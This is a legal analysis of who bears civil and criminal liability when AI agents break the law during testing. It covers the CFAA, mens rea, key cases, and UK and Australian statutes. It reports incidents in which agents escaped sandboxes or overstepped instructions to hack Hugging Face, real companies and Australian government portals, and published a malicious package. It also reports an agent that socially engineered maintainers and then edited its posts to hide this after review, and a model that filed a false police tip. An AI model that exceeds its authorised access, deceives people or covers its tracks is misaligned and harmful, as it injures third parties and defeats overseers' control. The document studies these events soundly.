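# Who is legally responsible when an AI agent breaks the law during testing

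## What the agents did, and who could be made to answer

In 2026, several AI developers and one government institute that tests AI disclosed that AI agents under test had entered real computer systems or deceived real people. Here, "agent" means software that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, not the legal sense of a person who acts on another's behalf. Some of these agents had been instructed to break into a fictional target, but no human had told any of them to go after the real organisations and people they reached.

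A person who did the same things would usually have committed a crime, and the victims could have sued for their losses. But no one can prosecute or sue an AI agent. The people and companies subject to the law did not order the acts and generally learned of them days or months later. To hold someone responsible, a court must therefore find fault in what people did beforehand, such as how they set up the test, or apply a rule that makes one party liable for harm done by another party or by a thing in its charge.

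US law has doctrines of both sorts, and English, Australian and EU law sometimes differ. No court appears to have applied any of these doctrines to an AI agent being tested. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic, one of the developers involved, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

### The incidents

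Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack to learn what it could do in the wrong hands. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent gets a made-up scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The evaluator (whoever runs the test) usually switches off the filters and monitoring that accompany a released model, because they would hide its full ability. The sandbox, a computing environment that keeps the agent away from other systems, should protect the outside world.

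The best-known failure began on 8 July 2026 at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company was testing an unreleased research model and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of the sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. They then used login credentials they found exposed on the internet to enter Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets, apparently to look for solutions to the test. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

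Accounts differ on how OpenAI, which was running the test, learned of the break-in, but in both Hugging Face noticed it first. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says it detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, warned Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. California's attorney general, who has since sued OpenAI, alleges that, by the company's own account, it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

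OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. The company found that in six of them, a Claude model had broken into real systems. All six were capture-the-flag exercises in environments supplied by a contractor, Irregular. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that they did have it.

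The six runs make up three incidents. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and 15 real systems ran it. The model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before stopping on its own. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, found all three incidents within a day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

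Anthropic found a fourth case in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, in a set that its first search had missed. The case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had a model read the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe. The total is four incidents and seven runs.

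The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agent internet access, so its incident did not involve an escape. Between 25 and 28 July, during a hacking test, the agent studied a volunteer who maintains a public software project. It invented accounts to fake independent support, and messaged real people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. After a human reviewer challenged its contribution, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The law firm Lowenstein reports in a briefing for company lawyers that the institute's general security monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July and that staff contained it within about an hour. GitHub, which hosts the project, suspended the agent's account. The model was again Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*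 (2026).

Meta has said that a misconfiguration during testing let one of its models reach the internet and hack another company. Google made a similar disclosure in September. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press report of 24 September, mentions both briefly.

OpenAI's agents also reached government websites. One of them got into a data portal run by Services Australia, which administers the Medicare health scheme, and opened non-public files but no individual's medical records. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that this happened on 18 June, while the agent was researching public spending on medicines during internal work at OpenAI. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) also lists two state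 bodies, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health, and mentions a fourth case, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which OpenAI considered consistent with ordinary public access.

OpenAI found the Australian breaches in mid-August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. It notified Medicare on 10 September by emailing a general inbox, and the prime minister made the breaches public on 23 September. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI agents also tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website. The agents copied publicly available data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without authorisation from OpenAI's trainers.

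The last incident, on 18 July, involved no break-in. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through an automated exercise that had it invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page requesting information about an unsolved killing, it filled in the form as a possible witness and wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description of a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes, citing Anthropic's own report, that the instructions did not prohibit submitting forms.

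The tip ended up in the police website's spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, and they called the delay unacceptable.

Unlike most of the victims, Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself. The Australian government, the Philadelphia police and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach all learned from the developer. A victim who does not know of a break-in cannot sue over it, and most of the evidence is in the logs of the companies that might be sued. Those companies' first accounts may also change. In July Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models.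 In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed.

### Crimes, civil claims and the status of software

An event like the Hugging Face break-in can lead to two kinds of legal proceeding. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, and the punishment for a conviction is a fine or, for a human being, prison. In a civil case a claimant asks a court for compensation or for an order to do something or to stop. The claimant is usually the injured party, though the state can also bring civil cases and can sometimes collect financial penalties in them. The same facts can support both kinds of case, but the standards of proof differ. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A civil claimant in the United States must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence". English and Australian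 courts apply much the same test, which they call the "balance of probabilities". A developer could therefore lose a civil case over a test even if the evidence was too weak for a criminal conviction.

Most crimes require both an act and a mental element, the state of mind that lawyers call mens rea. The Philadelphia tip shows how an AI agent can separate the two. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime (the act) while knowing that one has none (the mental element). Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and sent the tip. The people who ran the exercise were capable of the knowledge the statute requires, but none of them knew that the tip existed until more than two months later. The model's act and the staff's knowledge therefore do not together make up the offence, at least not without some further rule that joins them.

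How serious this gap is depends on which mental element the offence requires. Intent and knowledge are the most demanding. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a prosecutor would have to show that somebody saw the danger in the test and went ahead anyway. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would, whether or not one noticed the risk. It is the basis of most civil claims for accidental harm and of relatively few crimes. Under strict liability, the claimant or prosecutor need not prove any of these. The serious hacking offences require one of the more demanding elements, which is why the lawyers who spoke to Tucker expected criminal investigations to face a very high burden. One of them, the former Justice Department official Kiran Raj, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company, even if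 the agent could be said to have one.

Software cannot be prosecuted because it is not a legal person. Courts and legislatures distinguish persons, who can hold rights and owe duties, from things, which cannot. Legal persons do not have to be human, and companies and many public bodies already qualify, so a legislature could in principle add AI systems. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but the Commission did not take it up.

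The obstacle to holding an AI model itself liable is mostly practical. A company has assets that can pay a fine and directors who can change how it behaves. An AI model owns nothing, so a judgment against it would compensate nobody, and it is far from clear how a court could punish it. Treating the model as the wrongdoer might also help the company that built it avoid responsibility. US courts have long assumed that a machine cannot be a defendant. In *United States v. Athlone Industries*, a 1984 case about defective baseball-pitching machines, a federal appeals court remarked in passing that robots cannot be sued, and the case went ahead against the company.

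### Possible defendants and claimants

The developer, the company that built the model, is the obvious defendant. It chose how to train the model, usually decides which safeguards to switch off for a test, and has money. The developer may be more than one legal person. Both suits against OpenAI so far name the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC.

The developer is often also the evaluator, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face case, but the two can be different organisations. Irregular supplied the environments in which Claude broke into outside companies, so a victim could plausibly sue Irregular, Anthropic or both, and the two could then dispute who should have checked the network connection. The UK institute ran its own test on a model that Anthropic had built. The institute looks like the more natural defendant there because it granted the internet access,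 but it is part of a government. English courts presume that a statute does not bind the Crown unless it does so expressly or by clear implication, which makes a prosecution of the institute unlikely. Civil claims are easier, because since 1947 people have been able to sue the Crown for the civil wrongs of its servants.

Individual employees can also be sued or prosecuted. An engineer who connected the wrong network, or a manager who approved a test despite a warning, is not exempt from criminal law because they were acting as an employee. In a civil case, a claimant would normally prefer to sue the employer, which can pay. A prosecutor would have to show that the particular person had the state of mind the offence requires, and when a large team runs thousands of automated tests, there may be no such person.

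The last party that might be held responsible is the maker of software used in the test. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores and distributes software packages. A claim against JFrog looks weak because Artifactory's ordinary purpose is to supply packages, and OpenAI made it part of the barrier around agents with advanced hacking skills. JFrog could argue that it never sold the product for that use, which would be harder for a company that sells sandboxes specifically for testing agents to argue.

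Organisations whose systems an agent entered have the strongest claims, because they can show the costs of investigating, replacing credentials and rebuilding servers. Claims are weaker for people with smaller or less certain losses, such as the Hugging Face users whose credentials the agents used and the owners of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package. The people whom the UK institute's agent tried to trick may have lost only time. GitHub has a different kind of claim, because it confirmed that the agent's activity violated its terms of service, and Lowenstein suggests that breach of contract may be the most immediate basis for legal action when an agent breaks a platform's rules. Public authorities can be victims, as Services Australia and the Philadelphia police were, and can also enforce the law on behalf of everyone else.

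### Investigations and lawsuits so far

No criminal charge against a developer, an evaluator or an employee appears to have become public. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but as of 24 September the FBI had not announced any investigation, according to Tucker. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that month that the bureau needed to concentrate its resources on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", which would not include a test that went wrong. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more generally that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thought the department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and that the decision would depend on whether prosecutors wanted to make an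 example of one.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has opened an inquiry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability, which he opposed.

The states have gone further than the federal government. A coalition of state attorneys general has demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced. (The announcement describes the model as one that OpenAI had "released". By OpenAI's account it was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, and the difference matters, because rules about products on the market may not apply to a model that never left the laboratory.)

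In the first known lawsuit, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's hacking statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system "or causes" someone or something else to access it. LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

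Section 1714.46 removes one defence, but the claimant must still prove everything else, including that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The parties will probably dispute early on whether LASST can sue at all, because section 502 gives its civil remedy to owners and lessees of the affected computers or data, and the servers belonged to Hugging Face.

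California filed its own suit on 16 November, after an investigation that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had announced in September (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about unreasonable interference with rights that the whole public shares. The suit does not depend on showing that OpenAI hacked anyone. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that the company misled the public about its precautions.

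The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little beyond blog posts and redacted correspondence. The state still has to prove these allegations, but if it has described the admission fairly, it would be hard for OpenAI to take back.

California wants a court order that would change how OpenAI runs its tests. It also wants civil penalties for each proven violation, which EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports as $2,500 each. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court counted every person OpenAI misled. Even so, OpenAI probably has most reason to fear the court order.

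An Australian government task force is investigating the breach of the Medicare portal, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 29 September and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to appear before the Australian parliament. METR, a private nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It has also signed an agreement with Anthropic for an independent investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR cannot compel anyone to testify, but its publications could be used as evidence.

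Neither lawsuit comes from an organisation whose systems an agent is known to have entered. Hugging Face does not appear to have sued, and no settlement with any victim has become public.

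## Hacking laws and the requirement of intent

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of the federal criminal code. The 1984 version protected only government computers and machines holding national-security or financial data. In 1996 Congress extended it to every "protected computer", which includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. This covers practically every computer connected to the internet, including the systems the agents entered.

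Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing how close the Hugging Face attack comes to a crime under this law. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long accounts of what happened at OpenAI. He said the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession. Ohm is right about the acts, but his substitution also adds intent, because an employee who did these things would have meant to break in. The CFAA's main offences require intent, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to break in.

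### What each offence requires

The CFAA covers more than hacking. In *Cybercrime and the Law*, an overview for Congress, Berris (2020) counts seven categories of prohibited conduct. Several require an element that nobody has alleged about the tests, such as intent to defraud. The two closest to the facts are section 1030(a)(2), which covers obtaining information, and section 1030(a)(5), which covers damaging computers and has three versions.

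| Provision | What the defendant must do | Mental element for access | Mental element for damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Access a computer without authorization, or exceed authorized access, and obtain information | Intentional | No damage needed |
| (a)(5)(A) | Transmit a program, code or command that causes damage | No access needed, but the transmission must be knowing | Intentional |
| (a)(5)(B) | Access a computer without authorization and cause damage | Intentional | Reckless |
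| (a)(5)(C) | Access a computer without authorization and cause damage and loss | Intentional | None |

"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. "Loss" means the victim's reasonable costs, including the cost of responding to the break-in and restoring what it affected. The Hugging Face attack fits (a)(2) most easily, because the agents obtained information by downloading four private code repositories. It is more debatable whether they caused damage, because they copied the repositories without destroying them, and courts have disagreed about whether copying alone impairs a system's integrity.

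Under (a)(5)(B), recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access itself must be intentional. The provision suits a case where a hacker breaks in to look around and recklessly crashes a server. Recklessness is also the natural accusation against a company that switches off safeguards and then runs a hacking test, but it would not be enough to convict the company under this provision. Even if a jury decided that OpenAI had seen a serious risk that its agents would escape and had gone ahead anyway, the prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers. Only then would OpenAI's recklessness matter, and only in relation to damage to those computers.

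The other two versions of (a)(5) also require intent. Under (a)(5)(C), the damage can be accidental, but the access must be intentional. Under (a)(5)(A), the prosecutor must prove that somebody knowingly caused the transmission and intended the damage. That would be an obstacle in the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 real systems ran, even though the prosecutor would not have to prove access. None of the four provisions covers a person who was merely careless about whether a program would get into someone else's computer.

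Congress seems to have excluded accidental access on purpose. The 1984 Act applied to people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorization. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally", and the Senate committee explained that it did not want to punish people who access someone else's files by mistake.

In the capture-the-flag tests, the evaluator did want the agent to break into a computer, so a prosecutor could argue that Anthropic intended an intrusion and got the wrong victim. In criminal law, someone who shoots at one person and hits another is still guilty of an intentional crime. But that rule applies because shooting at the first person was already a crime, whereas Anthropic was entitled to attack a practice machine built for the test.

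Recent Supreme Court cases suggest that a mistaken belief that one has permission can be a defense to a hacking charge, though a prosecutor might argue that "intentionally" applies only to the access. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), which concerned doctors who prescribed opioids, the Court held that prosecutors must prove a doctor knew or intended that the prescription was unauthorized, because the lack of authorization separated a crime from ordinary medicine. Permission plays much the same part in hacking law, since breaking into computers with the owner's consent is a normal job in the security industry.

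OpenAI's agents tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website. The CFAA punishes attempts as well as completed crimes, but an attempt generally requires an intention to commit the crime, so the law on attempts does not extend liability to people who lacked that intention.

### Programs that go further than their authors meant

The closest precedent is almost as old as the statute. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Morris wanted to demonstrate how poor security was on the early internet, and he designed the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, so that copies would not pile up on it. A system administrator could have kept the worm out by making a computer always report that it had a copy,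 so Morris programmed the worm to install itself anyway every seventh time it received that response.

The worm copied itself far too often, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed severely or crashed. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris under an earlier version of (a)(5), which covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused a loss. Morris appealed, arguing that the government should have had to prove that he also intended the harm. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000.

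*Morris* would help a prosecutor in a case about AI agents. A person can evidently commit a hacking offence through a program that runs without further instructions, on machines whose owners they have never heard of. If the access is intentional, causing more harm than planned is no defence. The present (a)(5)(C) works in much the same way.

The case does not resolve the question of access, because Morris designed his worm to get into other people's computers by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in a mail program. He misjudged how many copies it would make and what they would do. OpenAI, by contrast, had put its agents in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them out of other people's computers. A closer comparison would be a student who released a worm on a supposedly closed laboratory network and then discovered that it had an outside connection. The Second Circuit did not have to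 decide whether that student would be guilty, but under the statute's wording the student probably would not be.

The same difference weakens the comparison with a more recent case, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021). A federal court in Georgia found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA after a remote software update unintentionally damaged the car's system. The court decided only whether the claim could proceed, so the owner had not yet proved anything. More importantly, Porsche was alleged to have accessed the car through an update it chose to send. Nobody at OpenAI chose to connect to Hugging Face's servers in order to run code on them.

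Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, cite both cases in support of liability. They argue that a prosecutor or civil claimant could describe the OpenAI test as reckless disregard of a known risk, because the company told a highly capable model to exploit software, deliberately disabled its safeguards and left it a restricted link to the outside world. That is a plausible account of recklessness, but (a)(5)(B) requires intentional access to the outside computers, and on this theory OpenAI only disregarded the risk that its agents would gain access. Cohen and colleagues quote the full provision, including the words "intentionally accesses", but do not explain how a prosecutor would prove that part.

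### Who accesses the computer, and with what authorization

The leading Supreme Court decision on authorization is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because authorization under the CFAA depends on whether a person may enter a computer, or a particular part of it, not on their reasons for doing so. The Court compared this question to whether a gate is up or down.

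The agents got into Hugging Face with other people's credentials and through security flaws, so a developer would have little hope of arguing that the entry was authorized. The same goes for the companies that Claude broke into. *Van Buren* matters more for the milder incidents. Anyone could fill in the Philadelphia police form, so sending a false tip through it looks like misuse of permitted access, which may break other laws but probably not the CFAA. Copying public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission is similar. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, concluded that the CFAA probably does not forbid automated copying from websites open to everyone.

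A harder question is who "accesses" a computer when software does the work. The closest answer is Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, which the Ninth Circuit issued on 4 August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant off its site. When Perplexity did not, Amazon sued and obtained a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending.

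The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person or an organisation such as a company. It described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the court treated the shopper as the person who used the tool to access Amazon's computers. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies to the CFAA even in civil cases.

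This ruling is harder for a developer to use in a testing case, because a test has no shopper. OpenAI set the task and ran the agents for its own purposes, so if the agents were a tool, OpenAI was using it. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), took the decision to mean that a person does the accessing and the difficulty is working out which person. That is easier in the testing cases than it was in Amazon's. The court also left open whether a company could control an agent in such a way that the company itself gained entry.

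A prosecutor who showed that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers through a tool would still have to show that the access was intentional. A tool's actions are good evidence of its user's intention only when the user knows what the tool is doing. If the agent is only a tool, it is also harder to argue that the agent's own apparent purpose, which its reasoning trace may record in detail, satisfies the statute. Smith stressed that the decision was limited to the facts before the court and did not create a new legal regime for AI agents. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how the court would treat a real break-in, though it makes a novel reading of the CFAA less likely in the circuit where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

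The position would change if staff discovered that an agent was inside someone else's system and let it continue, because from then on they would have chosen the access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA because it kept causing messages to appear on Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. OpenAI says it first became suspicious on 19 July, six days after its agents had taken the repositories. If evidence in the California lawsuits showed that employees had known earlier and had not intervened, it would support a hacking charge more than any amount of proof that the sandbox was badly built.

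### How prosecutors are likely to approach it

Justice Department policy settles the question of mistaken permission for federal prosecutors. According to Johnson, they must be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Anthropic's staff thought that their test environments had no internet connection, so they did not know that Claude was attacking a real company. OpenAI's staff believed that the sandbox was working. On those facts, a prosecutor who followed the policy could not bring an (a)(2) charge against either group.

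The department can change the policy, a defendant cannot ask a court to enforce it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or private claimants. But it probably reflects the best reading of the statute, at least after *Ruan*.

Executive Order 14409, however, seems at first to make prosecution more likely. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, five weeks before the Hugging Face attack began. According to Cohen and colleagues, section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to "illegally access or damage" a computer. The order gives the example of people who use AI agents to unlawfully obtain data that is then used for a criminal or unlawful purpose. Cohen and colleagues think the order and the incidents together create a risk of prosecution that companies did not face a few months earlier.

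That may overstate its effect. An executive order cannot add to a criminal statute, and *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from another law firm, Alston & Bird, notes that this one does not expand the CFAA. The word "illegally" also leaves the main question open, since a developer uses AI illegally only if the developer has the mental state that the CFAA requires. The example about agents fits criminals who send an agent to steal data much better than it fits a company whose agent went looking for the answers to a test.

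Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Bailey also doubted that amending the law would help much, because hacking statutes are meant to be technology-neutral. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, written for the legal website Just Security, Sokhansanj (2026) also sees the problem as hacking law's assumption that a human intended the break-in, but thinks Congress may need to act. Masnick expects no CFAA violation either, and adds that the agents did little real damage compared with the Morris worm. The limited damage could well influence a prosecutor's decision, although (a)(2) does not require any damage.

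The doubters have the better reading of the statute. The most interesting reply to them comes from Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, who argued to Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know what its agents could do. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju thinks, another one would be "at a minimum knowing".

A developer that has read about the Hugging Face attack knows that its agents might break into something, but that doesn't mean it knows, during a particular test, that they are doing so. Anthropic's first review found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had learned that figure and then run another 100,000 tests under the same conditions, it could have expected about four more, and a break-in would arguably have been practically certain. American law often treats practical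 certainty about a result as knowledge, or even as intention, but courts hesitate to do so when the certainty comes from statistics about unidentified victims. For example, a construction company that puts up enough tall buildings can be almost sure that some worker will die, but nobody concludes that it kills workers intentionally. A developer that kept testing in an environment it knew was leaking would be in a much worse position than the builder, because it could simply close the leak. I would still expect most courts to call that recklessness rather than knowledge or intention.

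Alston & Bird also raise the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that defendants count as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An evaluator who suspected that a sandbox had an internet connection and told staff not to check might fit that description, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor does not. The doctrine is also a substitute for knowledge, so a court might not accept it where the statute requires intent.

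Alston & Bird conclude that a charge is hard to prove when an agent does something its developer neither anticipated nor authorized, but say that earlier incidents, ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change that conclusion. Disabled controls are weak evidence of intent in such tests because testers normally switch safeguards off. Ignored warnings would be more damaging, particularly a warning that the network was open.

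### The civil claim under the CFAA

Section 1030(g) allows anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation" of the Act to sue the violator for compensation or a court order. The claimant has to prove a violation, so the mental elements in the table apply here too. Cohen and colleagues describe the section as a possible route to damages on theories of recklessness or foreseeability, but it does not create a separate, less demanding offence. The claimant does face a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor does. Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI more likely than not accessed its computers intentionally. This lower standard helps when the evidence of intention is mixed, but makes little difference when there is hardly any evidence.

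The claim must also involve one of five listed kinds of harm. For a business, the usual one is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The costs of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems count, so Hugging Face would probably meet the threshold easily. Amazon tried to meet it by counting the hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block the Assistant, but Smith did not decide whether such costs qualify. The owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's malicious package might each have lost less than $5,000, and it is unclear whether they could combine their losses.

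A claimant who relies on the $5,000 threshold alone can recover only economic damages. Claimants must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The discovery date matters for victims who did not know an agent had been in their systems until the developer told them.

Finally, section 1030(g) rules out any claim for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. Congress added this exclusion in 2001, after owners of Toshiba laptops had used the CFAA to sue over faulty floppy-disk controllers and Toshiba had agreed to a settlement worth about $2 billion. A complaint that OpenAI trained its model badly, or wrote a sandbox with a hole in it, would come close to what Congress excluded. A complaint about how OpenAI ran the test, for example by leaving an agent unsupervised, is less obviously about design. But since either complaint would fail without intentional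 access, the exclusion bars few claims that would otherwise succeed. It also applies only to CFAA claims, so it does not affect ordinary negligence claims under state law.

California's hacking statute, on which the nonprofit LASST relies in its suit against OpenAI, is somewhat more favourable to claimants than the CFAA. It uses "knowingly" where the CFAA uses "intentionally", and it also covers people who cause a computer to be accessed. In the Perplexity case, Amazon pointed to other differences, such as a broader definition of "access" and simpler rules on permission. The Ninth Circuit still found the state claim as unlikely to succeed as the federal one, because the state law also concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. California courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a state statute, so LASST can still argue for a broader one.

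### English and Australian hacking law

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 explicitly requires knowledge. A person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the intended access is unauthorised and the person knows that it is. The intent does not have to be directed at any particular computer, so someone who released a worm like Morris's could not avoid liability by saying he didn't know where it would spread. But an evaluator who sends an agent to attack a practice machine does not commit this offence, because the access the evaluator intends is authorised.

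Section 3 deals with damage and carries up to ten years in prison. It covers anyone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows that the act is unauthorised, and either intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about whether the act will do so. "Doing" an act includes causing it, so the section is easier to apply to someone who works through software. But as in the CFAA's (a)(5)(B), recklessness can replace only the intention to cause harm, not the knowledge that the act is unauthorised.

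In the UK AI Security Institute's test, staff deliberately gave the agent internet access, which makes carelessness easier to argue than in the OpenAI case. But a charge under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act would require someone who knew that the agent was acting without authorisation on other people's computers, and the institute says its staff contained the activity within about an hour of the alert. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by a London law firm, identifies a possible gap in the Act and raises the question of whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence. The Act also has no counterpart to section 1030(g), so a victim in England would have to base a compensation claim on another area of law.

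Australia's federal Criminal Code has a similar offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, meaning data behind an access control. The non-public files on the Medicare portal may well qualify. But the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says it didn't find out about the June breach until mid-August.

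## Recklessness: running a test despite a known risk

There is no public evidence that anyone who ran these tests wanted a break-in, but some of them may have known one was possible and gone ahead anyway. That could be recklessness, which is easier to prove than intent or knowledge.

### What counts as reckless

The usual American definition of recklessness comes from section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Under the Code, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk that an element of the offence exists or will result from their conduct. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from the way a law-abiding person would act in their situation. The Code is not itself law, but many states have copied this definition, and the Supreme Court used much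 the same one in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages.

A prosecutor therefore has to win on four questions:

- Was there a substantial risk? The Code sets no percentage, and the answer depends partly on what could go wrong. A one-in-a-hundred chance of killing someone may well be substantial when the same chance of scratching a car is not.
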